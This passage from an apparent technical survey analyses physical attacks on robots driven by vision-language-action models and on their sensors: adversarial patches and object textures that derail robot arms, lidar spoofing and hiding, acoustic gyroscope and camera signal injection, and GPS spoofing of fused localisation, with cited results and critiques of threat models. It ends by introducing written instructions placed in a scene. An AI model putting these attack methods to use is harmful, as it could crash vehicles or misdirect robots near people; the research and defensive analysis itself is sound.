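Here $x$ is the picture without the card, $p$ is the printed pattern, $v$ is the viewing conditions and $R(p, v)$ is how the pattern looks under them. The mask $M$ is 1 for the pixels the card covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) limits the mask to 50 by 50 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, or about 5% of the area. Each of the 7,500 numbers inside the square may take any value, so the L2 norm of the change can reach 87, compared with 12.2 if every number in the picture changes by 8/255.

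### What the budget has to specify

The size of a patch is best given in centimetres, because the share of the picture it fills depends on the camera. An 18 by 18 cm card fills 5% of the picture if the camera's view covers 80 by 80 cm of table, but only 1.3% if the view is twice as wide and twice as long. The threat model also has to specify where the card may go. If the card may cover the cup, the attacker needs no special pattern, so Lu and colleagues chose positions that left the objects visible.

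Colour is a limit too, because printers can't reproduce every colour that a computer can specify. The last item is whether the card looks plausible enough that people who see it would leave it where it is. This depends on the place as much as the pattern, since a bright abstract print might pass for a place mat in a kitchen but look very odd in a factory.

### Optimising over expected views

A pattern that fools a model in one photograph may fail when the camera moves a few centimetres. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by optimising the average result over many views. In the notation above, for a wrong label $y^*$ that the attacker wants, the objective is

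$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\big[\log P(y^* \mid \tilde{x}(p, v))\big],$$

where $V$ is the range of angles, distances and lighting that the attacker expects. Suppose one pattern always works from one of ten angles and works 10% of the time from the other nine, while another works 70% of the time from all ten. The first succeeds in 19% of views on average and the second in 70%, so the method favours the second. (The logarithm makes the real comparison slightly different.) Athalye and colleagues still limited how much the object's appearance could change, but averaged that limit over the views as well. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles.

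*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the limit on visible change. It also averaged over background pictures and sticker positions, so one printed sticker could work in scenes the attacker had never seen. With the sticker beside a banana, a classifier labeled the image a toaster.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier read it as a speed limit. They also penalised colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour $c$ in the pattern, the penalty multiplies its distances from all the printable colours $q$:

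$$\sum_{c} \prod_{q} |c - q|.$$

If a printer can produce greys of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a grey of 0.5 has no penalty, and a grey of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024, the product of its distances from the three printable greys. The stickers made the classifier output the chosen label in 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving car. The classifier wasn't driving the car, so this per-frame rate doesn't show whether a car would fail to stop. Finding that out would require tests on commercial cars.

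*Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) follows the idea from these classifiers to robots that navigate buildings, where attackers have altered the textures and shapes of objects along the route. In all of this work, the attacker assumes the range $V$ for the robot. If the attacker optimises for an overhead camera but the robot's camera is on its wrist, the average over $V$ covers the wrong views.

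### How much of the model the attacker needs

A VLA outputs a movement rather than a label, so attacks on robot arms usually try to push the predicted movement away from the model's original prediction or towards one the attacker wants. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. The longest tasks involve several steps.

Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the internals of one public model, called the surrogate, and none of the attacked model's. They look for a single "universal" patch that shifts the surrogate's internal description of the image as far as possible, in the hope that the attacked model's description will shift too. If a matrix $A$ converts one description into the other, and the part it fails to explain changes by at most $\varepsilon_E$ when the patch appears, then

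$$\|\Delta g\|_2 \ge \sigma_{\min}(A)\, \|\Delta z\|_2 - \varepsilon_E.$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the shift in the surrogate, $\Delta g$ is the shift in the attacked model, and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any direction. In the paper's measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation between two models' descriptions, which makes transfer plausible. But the formula gives no useful guarantee if $A$ shrinks even one direction almost to zero. A shift in the attacked model's description also may not make the arm drop anything.

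How well a patch made on one model works on another depends heavily on how closely the two are related. A patch made on OpenVLA cut the success rate of one retrained version, OpenVLA-OFT, from 98% to 6%. The average success rate of four other versions, each retrained on one group of tasks, fell from 97% to 44%. On π0, which has a different design and different training data, success fell only from 92% to 86%. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried the universal patch on a relative of π0. The model failed 26% of its tasks with the patch, 21% with an ordinary picture in the same place, and 14.5% with nothing there.

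In Han and colleagues' attack, the attacker sends pictures and instructions to the model and sees only the movements it returns. The attacker tries many slightly different patches and compares the results to estimate which changes help. The resulting patches made OpenVLA fail 86% of its tasks, but each patch takes 204,800 queries at the default setting. Nobody could feed that many invented pictures to someone else's physical robot, so this threat model suits a VLA that a company offers over the internet. An attacker with a private copy of OpenVLA could read its internals directly instead of relying on queries, and with that access the attack made every task fail.

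In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 steps of a run that may last 220 to 520, then keeps the patch fixed for the rest. The attacker has grey-box access, including to the model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image the model relies on for each word of the instruction. The method places the patch where attention is highest, then searches for a pattern that draws attention away from the objects named in the instruction and sharply bends the arm's path.

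The attack made 81% of runs fail on average when it had 30 steps to learn from, and 59% when it had 10. These rates may not count every failure. Wang and colleagues define the rate as the share of all runs that fail, yet they report 12% for an older attack on the longest tasks, where OpenVLA fails about 45% of the time without an attack. Perhaps they counted only runs that the robot completes without the patch.

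Computing this patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end graphics card, and an attacker would also need time to print and place it, so they would have to watch one run and attack a later one. That is realistic for a robot that repeats a task all day, but less so for one that gets a new instruction each time.

### Ordinary cards and where they lie

Any unfamiliar card in front of a camera may confuse a model. In Han and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no card and 39.5% with an ordinary, unoptimised picture. Reports of an attack's success rate should therefore include the failure rate with an ordinary card of the same size in the same place.

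In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared optimised patterns with a random one. They placed a flat 25 cm square card beneath an object that the robot had to move, and tested five models. They optimised the patterns on one of these, FastWAM, a "world action model" that learns to predict the scene as well as the movement. The random pattern reduced FastWAM's success rate from 95.5% to 62%, and the optimised ones reduced it to between 32% and 35%, so more than half of the drop came from having any such card there. On LaWAM, which the attacker had no access to, the random pattern reduced success only from 99% to 92%, while the optimised ones reduced it to between 37% and 42%.

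The card's position mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the same optimised cards elsewhere on the table, the five models succeeded in 50% to 91% of their tasks, compared with 24% to 50% when the card was beneath the object. An attacker can also use position to choose a target. In six tasks with two movable objects, the researchers moved the card from beneath the first object to beneath the second without changing its pattern. Only 17 of 600 runs succeeded, and in about 89% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. This is good evidence that the card mainly disrupts the handling of the object on top of it. The evidence would be stronger if a reverse test showed that the robot still handles the second object correctly when the card is under the first.

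### Textures on the object itself

A flat card looks different from every angle and may leave the picture when the camera moves. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, put the pattern on the surface of the object that the robot has to pick up, so that part of it is visible whenever the object is. The objective averages over the steps $t$ of the task and over several camera views $m$:

$$\max_{T} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,m}\Big[ L\big(\pi(O_{t,m}(T), \ell),\; a^*_{t,m}\big) \Big].$$

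Here $T$ is the texture, $O_{t,m}(T)$ is the image of the scene with that texture, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a^*_{t,m}$ is the movement the model would choose if the object looked normal. The function $L$ measures how far the model's movement departs from $a^*_{t,m}$.

An ordinary robot simulator can't calculate how a small change in the texture would alter the robot's movement. Chen and colleagues therefore used the simulator to draw the background and a second program, which can calculate this, to draw the object in the same position and light. They also gave more weight to moments when the image changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp. OpenVLA failed 88% of its tasks with the resulting textures, compared with 69% with textures optimised on a single frame, 31% with random noise on the object and 24% with the normal texture.

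Here the perturbation is again bounded by a norm, since each colour in the texture may change by at most 16, 32 or 64 levels out of 255. A bound makes more sense for a texture than for a card, because people know roughly what a soup tin should look like, while a card has no correct appearance. But Chen and colleagues call some changes of up to 64 levels nearly imperceptible, even though 64 levels is a quarter of the full range. Han and colleagues support their claim that their patches look natural with six automatic measures, including structural similarity, which earlier work on human perception had warned against. Testing plausibility would mean putting the cards and tins on a table and asking people whether anything looked wrong.

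### Results on real robots

Some published "physical" results come from a simulator. In their tables, Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues use "physical" for patches that they optimised on a model trained on real photographs and then tested on simulated tasks. The results below come from printed patterns and real robot arms.

| Attack | Access to the model | Constraint | Result on a real robot |
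|---|---|---|---|
| Universal patch (Lu and colleagues) | Internals of a different public model | About 5% of the image in simulation | Every attacked run failed in three tasks, with three repetitions |
| Patch from the start of a run (Wang and colleagues) | Grey-box, plus the first steps of a run | 18 cm square, facing an overhead camera | Success fell from 72% to 12% in one task and from 58% to 8% in another |
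| Natural-looking patch (Han and colleagues) | White-box, or queries only | One card in view of a fixed camera | In one task, the arm stopped when the card appeared and resumed when it was removed; no rates |
| Object-associated patch (Liu and colleagues) | Internals of a different model | 25 cm square in simulation, linked to a chosen object | The patches disrupted tasks; no rates in the main text |
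| Texture (Chen and colleagues) | White-box, plus a 3D model of the object | Colours on a 3D-printed object | About 67% of tasks failed, against 41% to 51% with a flat patch |

The clearest figures come from Wang and colleagues, who ran OpenVLA-7B 50 times per task with the card and 50 times without it. With the card, successes fell from 36 to 6 on one task and from 29 to 4 on another. Chance can't explain differences that large, but an ordinary 18 cm card might also cause some of the drop, and the paper reports no such control for the real arm. The evidence for the universal patch is much weaker, because even nine failures in nine attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 70%.

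Some of these assumptions are easy for a real attacker to meet. Anyone can download OpenVLA, and a visitor can usually see whether a camera hangs above the table. A fixed scene is realistic in a factory where the same parts arrive in the same place, but not in a home, where people move the cup, the card and sometimes the camera.

A privately retrained model is harder to access. Chen and colleagues' attacker must also supply the object the robot handles. A stranger can't easily repaint someone's cup, but a packaging company could put a texture on thousands of boxes. Liu and colleagues used exact depth and object positions from a simulator to design their patch, but an attacker placing the finished card only needs to know which object to put on it. The card is 25 cm across, so it would be easy to notice.

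### Objects that mislead camera and lidar together

Paint and paper mainly affect the camera. A lidar measures shape, so a delivery robot that compares the two sensors might detect an obstacle that a pattern has hidden from its camera. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked this safeguard in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* by altering the shape of objects such as traffic cones. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar scan, so they could search for a shape that made the combined system fail to detect the object.

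One attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on the perception software of open-source self-driving systems. Researchers 3D-printed the objects used in the attack and recorded them with a real camera and lidar to check that it still worked on physical objects. Crashes happened only in simulation, where a car running one of these systems hit the object every time.

Such an attack has geometric limits: the size of the object, how far its surface may depart from an ordinary cone, and where on the road it may stand. Deception is also more useful here than in the stop-sign case, because the car would brake for an ordinary obstacle but crashes into one it can't detect. A second sensor still makes the attack harder, since the attacker has to know how both sensors' data are processed and manufacture a solid object. But two sensors don't provide independent evidence when both observe the same altered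 object. A bumper switch on a delivery robot would still detect the cone, but only after contact.

### How patches fail

A patch weakens quickly with distance because its share of the image falls with the square of the distance. In Han and colleagues' white-box tests, a patch covering 5% of the image made 99% of tasks fail. A patch covering 2% made 77% fail, and at 1% or less the effect was modest. If the tabletop arm's camera sees 80 by 80 cm, the 10 cm card in its threat model covers 1.6% of the image, so it may be much weaker than an 18 cm card, which would cover about 5%.

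Suppose the delivery robot's camera takes square images with a 90-degree field of view, and someone has put a 50 cm sticker on a wall ahead. The sticker fills 6% of the image from 1 metre away but only 0.7% from 3 metres. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels between those points in two seconds, so the sticker has little time to work unless the robot stops in front of it.

Viewing angle affects flat patches because they look narrower and distorted from the side. A patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera shows only half its area. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a flat patch that had made every task fail caused failure in only 67% of runs when the camera angle changed, and in 63% when objects rotated. Their textures caused failure in 81% to 88% of runs under similar changes.

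The effect of lighting is harder to judge from these experiments. When Chen and colleagues left the scene's lighting out of the program that draws the object, the failure rate dropped from 88% to 77%, so a wrong guess about the light probably weakens the attack. Either blurring or compressing the image lowered Wang and colleagues' average rate by less than two percentage points.

An attacker also has to allow for objects covering part of the pattern. A cup with an 8 cm base covers only 8% of a 25 cm card, but the gripper hides more of the card as it nears the cup, when a small error is most likely to spoil the grasp. A printed sentence doesn't depend on an exact pattern, because it only has to be legible to the model.

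Finally, a pattern made on one model may not work on another. Textures that Chen and colleagues made on OpenVLA caused 62% to 71% of tasks to fail on its retrained version, depending on the group of tasks, but only 28% to 37% on π0.5, a newer relative of π0. Without an attack, π0.5 fails about 3% of its tasks, so a company that changes its robot's model can't assume that old patterns have stopped working.

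## Signals injected into cameras, lidar, inertial sensors and satellite positioning

Unlike someone who leaves a printed card on a table, an attacker who spoofs a sensor leaves the scene alone and makes the sensor misreport it, by sending it light, sound or radio waves. The sensor accepts the false signal because it arrives through the same physical channel as the genuine one, as *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. The reading is then roughly

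$$o_t = h(u_t + a_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the genuine physical signal, $a_t$ is the attacker's signal, and $h$ is the process that turns physics into numbers. (The sum is a simplification, since some signals act on the sensor's wiring or on the software that corrects its readings.) The attacker chooses $a_t$ but can't change $h$, so each sensor permits its own kinds of false reading. Someone with a laser may be able to make a lidar report a wall that isn't there, while someone with a loudspeaker can mostly make a gyroscope report that the robot is swaying.

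### False points in a lidar scan

A lidar calculates each distance from the speed of light $c$ and the delay $\Delta t$ between a laser pulse and its reflection:

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

An attacker who sends the lidar a pulse stronger than the real echo replaces the true echo delay with a false one. The lidar takes each point's direction from where it is scanning at that moment, so a mistimed pulse moves the false point only along the line of sight, 15 cm nearer or farther for each nanosecond.

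Attackers who send the lidar's own pulses back can only create false points farther from the lidar than their device. To make a false obstacle appear right in front of the robot, they have to predict the lidar's pulse and fire before it reaches them, which researchers call synchronisation.

Early lidar spoofing attacks added few false points. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports about 10 in 2017, 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020, although one of its figures shows only about 20 for 2019. These attacks covered less than 8 degrees, whereas a car just ahead normally returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao and colleagues therefore treated the false points as an adversarial example and looked for a pattern that a neural network would mistake for an obstacle. They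 used one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16, and the open-source driving software Baidu Apollo.

The later attacks also assumed that the attacker could place each point at will, and they had been tested only on the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues examined both limitations in a study of nine lidars. With better equipment, they added more than 6,000 points to the VLP-16's scan, across more than 80 degrees and from up to 10 metres away. That is enough to imitate a whole car, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector. It also means that defences can no longer assume a false car will have too few points.

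The other assumption failed on every lidar except the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues measured false points on seven models.

| Lidar | How it fires | False points added | Control over their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | One pulse at a time, predictably | 6,523 | Shape and distance |
| One other older model | Two pulses at once, predictably | 9,711 | Only in pairs at equal distances |
| Four newer models | At randomly varied times | 28 to 19,182 | Almost none |
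| One newer model | In pulse pairs with a recognisable spacing | 113 | At best, a random subset of a chosen shape |

Manufacturers vary the timing of lidar pulses, or mark them with a "fingerprint", mainly to stop lidars from interfering with each other. In Sato and colleagues' model, random timing scatters the false points along the line of sight with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 110 metres, depending on the lidar. When they simulated false cars with this scatter, the attack's average success rate was at most 34% for most detectors, compared with at least 88% without it. Fingerprinting reduced the success rate much less, by only 3% on average if it let through a random 100 points of a well-drawn car. So 100 points in the right places can be more effective than 19,000 scattered ones, and an attack budget that only counts points would rank these two attackers in the wrong order.

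### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

An attacker can hide an object from a lidar by flooding part of the scan with pulses so that the genuine reflections no longer register. This doesn't require placing points accurately or predicting the lidar's timing. An early demonstration hid a metal plate about 40 cm wide for less than four seconds. By 2023, Sato and colleagues could remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

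These attacks were all at short range, against targets that were stationary or moving slowly. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, listed earlier attempts and found none on a vehicle faster than 5 km/h or from more than 15 metres away. They built a roadside system that tracks a lidar automatically, and aimed it at a car approaching at up to 60 km/h from 110 metres away, with a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The table gives the share of measurements in which the car's detector missed the pedestrian, with and without the attack at 60 km/h.

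| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar without fingerprint: attacked / normal | Lidar with fingerprint: attacked / normal |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% / 24% | 100% / 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% / 6% | 100% / 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% / 11% | 100% / 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% / 0% | 87% / 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% / 0% | 50% / 51% |

The paper's headline figure of at least 96% applies to the lidar without a fingerprint, and the evidence for it is strong. That result matters because a car at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. For the fingerprinted lidar, the last row shows no effect, since the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. Even so, a car at 60 km/h goes from 30 metres to 20 in only 0.6 seconds, so a pedestrian who reappears at 30 metres may have reappeared too late.

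Software was not driving the car in those runs. To test whether false readings cause a crash, Sato and colleagues used a vehicle controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When they hid the inflatable car from its lidar, the vehicle drove into it. When they added a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These tests ran at 5 and 15 km/h with an older lidar, so they are weak evidence about robotaxis on fast roads. However, a delivery robot travels at about 5 km/h, so they may be the most relevant part of the paper for its threat model.

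The attacker's limits are mostly geometric. The laser needs a clear line of sight, and at 100 metres a small aiming error puts the beam metres off target. Sato and colleagues tested the attack on a straight, flat road and knew the height of the lidar. The attack is also weaker over wider angles. On one fingerprinted lidar, it removed 96% of the points within 20 degrees but only 38% within 60 degrees. Detectors seemed to miss the pedestrian only when at least 95% of the points were gone. At 10 metres, 20 degrees spans about 3.5 metres, which is enough to cover a pedestrian but not a car seen from the side.

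Electromagnetic interference needs much less aiming but must come from closer range. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports that such an attack hid objects from a VLP-16 lidar on a car moving at under 10 km/h in 167 of 200 attempts within 4 metres. Radar is also vulnerable to false echoes because, like lidar, it measures distance from the delay of a reflected signal, in this case a radio signal. But radar also measures speed from a shift in frequency, so an attacker must fake both to create a convincing false object.

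### Sound and inertial sensors

The gyroscope in a small robot contains a tiny vibrating structure that deflects when the robot turns. Sound at the structure's natural frequency can shake it enough to look like rotation. Son and colleagues demonstrated this attack on drones in 2015. A drone's controller uses the gyroscope's readings to keep the drone level, so it reacts to the false rotation and the drone crashes, as *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) recounts. *SoK* (2022), a review of spoofing attacks on robotic vehicles, gives a range of 37.58 metres for this work. The range depends on how loud the source is and how well the robot's casing muffles the sound.

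At the natural frequency, the false turning rate swings between positive and negative values, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019). If it has the form $A \sin(2\pi f t)$, then adding it up over time gives a heading error of at most

$$\frac{A}{\pi f}.$$

With $A = 1$ radian per second, an error that oscillates ten times a second shifts the estimated heading by at most 1.8 degrees, while one that oscillates once every ten seconds can shift it by 182 degrees. The attacker can sometimes produce the slower error, because sound slightly off the sensor's frequency causes a false reading that oscillates at the difference between the two frequencies.

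A false reading that is harmless to one robot can crash another. A drone responds to its gyroscope many times a second, so fast swings in the false readings are enough to bring it down. A four-wheeled delivery robot can't fall over in this way, and fast swings would hardly affect its heading. A slow swing, however, could send it down the wrong street if no other sensor corrects the error.

Later researchers extended the attack to accelerometers, and some gained more control over the readings. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) distinguishes "rocking" attacks, which fill the readings with arbitrary errors, from "rolling" attacks, which replace them completely. A threat model that lists only "acoustic attack" does not distinguish an attacker who can crash a drone from one who might steer it.

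### Light, sound and interference in cameras

A strong laser can saturate a camera's light sensor, so the picture no longer shows the scene. A projector can cast a false image onto a wall or directly into the lens. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that researchers have projected false road signs for cars this way, and that others have attacked the optical-flow sensors drones use to measure their own movement.

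Other attacks depend on how the camera works inside. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, describe several:

- Many cameras record a picture line by line. A light that switches on and off during this process leaves coloured stripes across it.
- Electromagnetic interference can corrupt lines on their way from the light sensor to the processor. The camera drops the damaged lines and decodes the colours of the following ones wrongly, which gives purple stripes.
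- Interference can also make the camera join parts of different frames, so that a strip of the scene is missing.
- Some cameras use an inertial sensor to correct for shaking. Ultrasound makes that sensor report movement, and the correction blurs a picture that was sharp.

Attackers can turn all of these signals on and off at will, whereas a printed card stays in view until somebody removes it. A laser that shines only while a gripper closes may leave no evidence. However, the attacker has to be present or leave a device behind. The effect also has to persist despite the robot's movement and the camera's automatic exposure, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey of embodied agents.

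### Phantom Menace: sensor attacks on robot arms

Lu and colleagues tried these camera attacks, along with blinding and projection, on four VLAs: OpenVLA, its retrained version OpenVLA-OFT, π0, and π0-fast, a variant of π0 that encodes its movements differently. They also attacked the microphone that picks up the user's instructions, either drowning out an instruction or adding a false one. Ultrasound or a laser can do either inaudibly.

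The researchers recorded or reconstructed the effect of each attack and applied it to images in the LIBERO simulator at weak, medium and strong settings. They then attacked a real arm that had to pick up blocks, with ten trials for each combination. Each cell below gives the average success rate over LIBERO's four task groups at the strong setting, then the number of successes on the real arm. The voice attacks had only one setting.

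| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Projected image | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Coloured stripes (laser) | 6%, 0/10 | 83%, 0/10 | 76%, 3/10 | 78%, 0/10 |
| Purple stripes (interference) | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
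| Missing strip (interference) | 2%, 0/10 | 66%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 | 76%, 0/10 |
| Blur (ultrasound) | 0%, 0/10 | 45%, 0/10 | 61%, 1/10 | 68%, 0/10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| False voice instruction | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

For camera attacks, the results don't support the "strong alignment" that Lu and colleagues see between simulation and reality, except perhaps with OpenVLA. Under the six strong camera attacks, π0-fast completed 75% of its simulated tasks but failed all 60 trials on the real arm. π0 also completed 75% in simulation, but only 11 of 60 on the arm. Ten trials per attack are too few for a precise rate, since ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. But chance can't explain gaps this large. The real signals may have been stronger than the simulated ones, or the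 models may have been more fragile after retraining on only one hour of recordings from the new arm. In either case, a team that had tested π0-fast only in simulation would have concluded that it withstands most camera attacks.

The paper attributes the apparent resilience of the π0 models to their use of several cameras, but it also suggests that they may have memorised which action belongs to which scene. The results without a usable instruction fit the second explanation, at least for some models. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 98% of the tasks in one group, presumably because the objects on the table revealed the task, but it completed only 10% in the group where the same scene can call for different actions. A robot can therefore appear robust in a test because it has memorised what to do in each scene.

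*Phantom Menace* assumes an attacker who doesn't know the model or the type of sensor. This makes the results look stronger than they are in one respect, because the blur attack needs a camera with stabilisation and the laser stripes need one that records line by line. An attacker who didn't know the sensor type would have to guess or bring several devices.

As a defence, Lu and colleagues retrained the models with camera attacks in 30% of the data. Under medium blur, average success rose from almost 0% to 44% for OpenVLA and from 68% to 97% for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA's success on normal pictures fell by about three percentage points. Retraining helped much less against a missing strip, raising OpenVLA's success only from 4% to 16%, and very little against projected images.

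The defence was tested against the same six types of attack used in training, although the abstract describes them as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. All the tests ran in simulation, which had badly underestimated the damage on the real arm. So the experiment doesn't show whether the defence would help a real robot or stop an attack its designers hadn't anticipated. The defence may also make the robot worse at ordinary tasks. According to the title of Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, robustness to changes in lighting can leave VLAs blind to colour, and an arm with that problem could not reliably carry out "put the red cup in the bowl".

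### False satellites and fused positions

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals. For each satellite $i$ at a known position $s_i$, it measures an apparent distance

$$\rho_i = \|x - s_i\| + c\,b,$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position and $b$ is the error of its clock. That leaves four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock), so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A timing error of one microsecond in a signal changes its apparent distance by 300 metres.

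A jammed receiver loses its position, which the robot's software can detect. A spoofed receiver measures a set of $\rho_i$ that agree with each other but correspond to a different $x$, so it reports a wrong position, and often a wrong time, with no sign of an error. Spoofing works because the real signals are very weak on arrival and the format of most civilian signals is public. Random noise would make the measurements from different satellites disagree, but spoofing makes their errors consistent with a single false position. Receivers near a single false transmitter tend to report the same wrong position.

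To lead a delivery robot to a chosen door, the attacker has to overpower the real signals, know where the robot really is, and stay within range as it moves. The robot's other sensors impose a further limit. Most self-driving vehicles combine satellite positioning with lidar, inertial sensors or wheel measurements, and give each source a weight that depends on its uncertainty. With a satellite position $z_g$ and a lidar-based position $z_l$, which have standard deviations $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_l$, the best combination is

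$$\hat{x} = w z_g + (1 - w) z_l, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_l^2}{\sigma_l^2 + \sigma_g^2}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_g$ is 1 metre and a false satellite position is 10 metres off to one side. On a street with many distinctive features, $\sigma_l$ might be 0.1 metres, which gives the satellite position a weight of 1% and moves the estimate by 10 cm. Between two long, plain walls, $\sigma_l$ might rise to 2 metres, which raises the weight to 80% and moves the estimate by 8 metres.

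The alarm also becomes less sensitive between the walls. The chi-squared value of the disagreement is $10^2/(0.1^2 + 1^2) = 99$ on the first street and $10^2/(2^2 + 1^2) = 20$ between the walls. With a threshold of 22.7, which allows one false alarm a day, the delivery robot's alarm would catch the error on the first street but miss the one between the walls.

*Drift with Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) attacks the fused localisation of self-driving cars through GPS alone. Its attack, FusionRipper, waits until position estimates from the other sources are uncertain, then shifts the false GPS position more aggressively. Once the fused estimate is far enough off, the lidar software may search the wrong part of the map for matching features and stop correcting the error. Fusion protects the robot most of the time, so a threat model should include attackers who can wait for the periods when it doesn't.

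An attacker with a laser could also corrupt the fused position through the lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false lidar signals to mislead the software that locates a vehicle by comparing its scans with a map. The position errors exceeded 4.2 metres with all three algorithms tested, more than the width of a typical lane. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces such attacks from the sensor to the crash and notes the conditions for each step. For example, hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the fusion and the attack continues without much interruption at close range. Reporting how many points an attack removed covers only the first of these steps.

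### A budget in physical units

Injected signals usually cause errors far too large to fit within a small norm bound. In the strong blinding attack of *Phantom Menace*, the recorded laser pattern makes up 90% of each pixel's value, so a pixel can change by 230 levels out of 255. The weak setting allows changes of 25 levels, which still exceeds the 16-level limit common in attacks on vision-language-action models.

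A larger norm ball wouldn't describe these attacks either, because the attacker can't make most of the changes inside it. For example, to simulate the missing strip at its strong setting in a picture with 224 rows, the simulation deletes the 67 rows below the top 67, moves everything beneath them up, and repeats the bottom 67 rows to fill the gap. Every pixel value comes from the real scene, but the cup is now in the wrong place. Random noise never produces such a picture, and a ball large enough to contain it also contains almost any other picture.

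For lidar, Sato and colleagues wrote the structure down. An attacker who wants a false point at $x_{ij}$ gets

$$\tilde{x}_{ij} = x_{ij} + \left(\delta^{\text{rand}}_{ij} + \delta^{\text{inner}}_{ij} + \delta^{\text{inter}}\right) \frac{x_{ij}}{\|x_{ij}\|}.$$

The fraction at the end is the direction of the laser, so all errors lie along that direction. The first error comes from random firing times and is zero for a lidar with predictable firing times. The second differs from point to point and is about 10 cm, and the third moves the whole false object back and forth by about 35 cm between frames. An earlier model added independent noise forwards, sideways and upwards, which overstated the errors and generally made the attack look less successful than it was.

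A sensor budget can follow the same approach. Instead of all readings near the true one, the permitted set contains everything that the attack can turn the true reading into:

$$S(o) = \{\, T_{\phi,\eta}(o) : \phi \in \Phi \,\}.$$

Here $T$ is the physical effect, $\phi$ is what the attacker chooses, $\Phi$ defines the limits on that choice, and $\eta$ is what the attacker can't control. The tester looks for the $\phi$ that is worst on average over $\eta$. Possible entries for the two running examples are below.

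| Sensor and effect | The attacker chooses, within limits | The attacker can't control | Duration and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, false object | Shape and distance of up to 1,000 points within 10 degrees | Errors of 10 cm per point and 35 cm per frame | 5 seconds, in line of sight within 30 m |
| Lidar, hidden object | Which area of 20 by 16 degrees to empty | Which 4% of the points remain | 10 seconds, in line of sight within 100 m |
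| Gyroscope, false rotation | When to start and stop, up to 1 radian per second | The timing of each swing | 30 seconds, within 5 m |
| Arm's camera, missing strip | When to start, up to 30% of the picture's height | Exact position of the strip | 2 seconds, beside the table |
| Satellite receiver, false position | Any position and time | Wheel, lidar and camera readings | 10 minutes, within radio range |

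The lidar limits draw on measurements that Sato and colleagues made on several lidar models. The durations and the other limits are illustrative. A team should replace them with measurements on its own sensors, and should especially check whether its lidar varies its firing times, because the first row doesn't apply to lidars that do.

The strongest attack setting isn't always the most damaging, so testing only at that setting can miss the worst case. In *Phantom Menace*, OpenVLA completed 46% of its tasks when images were divided into 16 stripes, the strongest setting, but 43% when they were divided into 12.

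## Written instructions in the scene and the behaviour of others

A robot can fail even when its sensors have not been spoofed and every reading is correct. Someone might tape a notice to a gate, leave boxes beside the pavement or walk close behind the robot. Its cameras and lidar would detect this accurately, but the robot could then choose the wrong action.

### Reading a sign and obeying it

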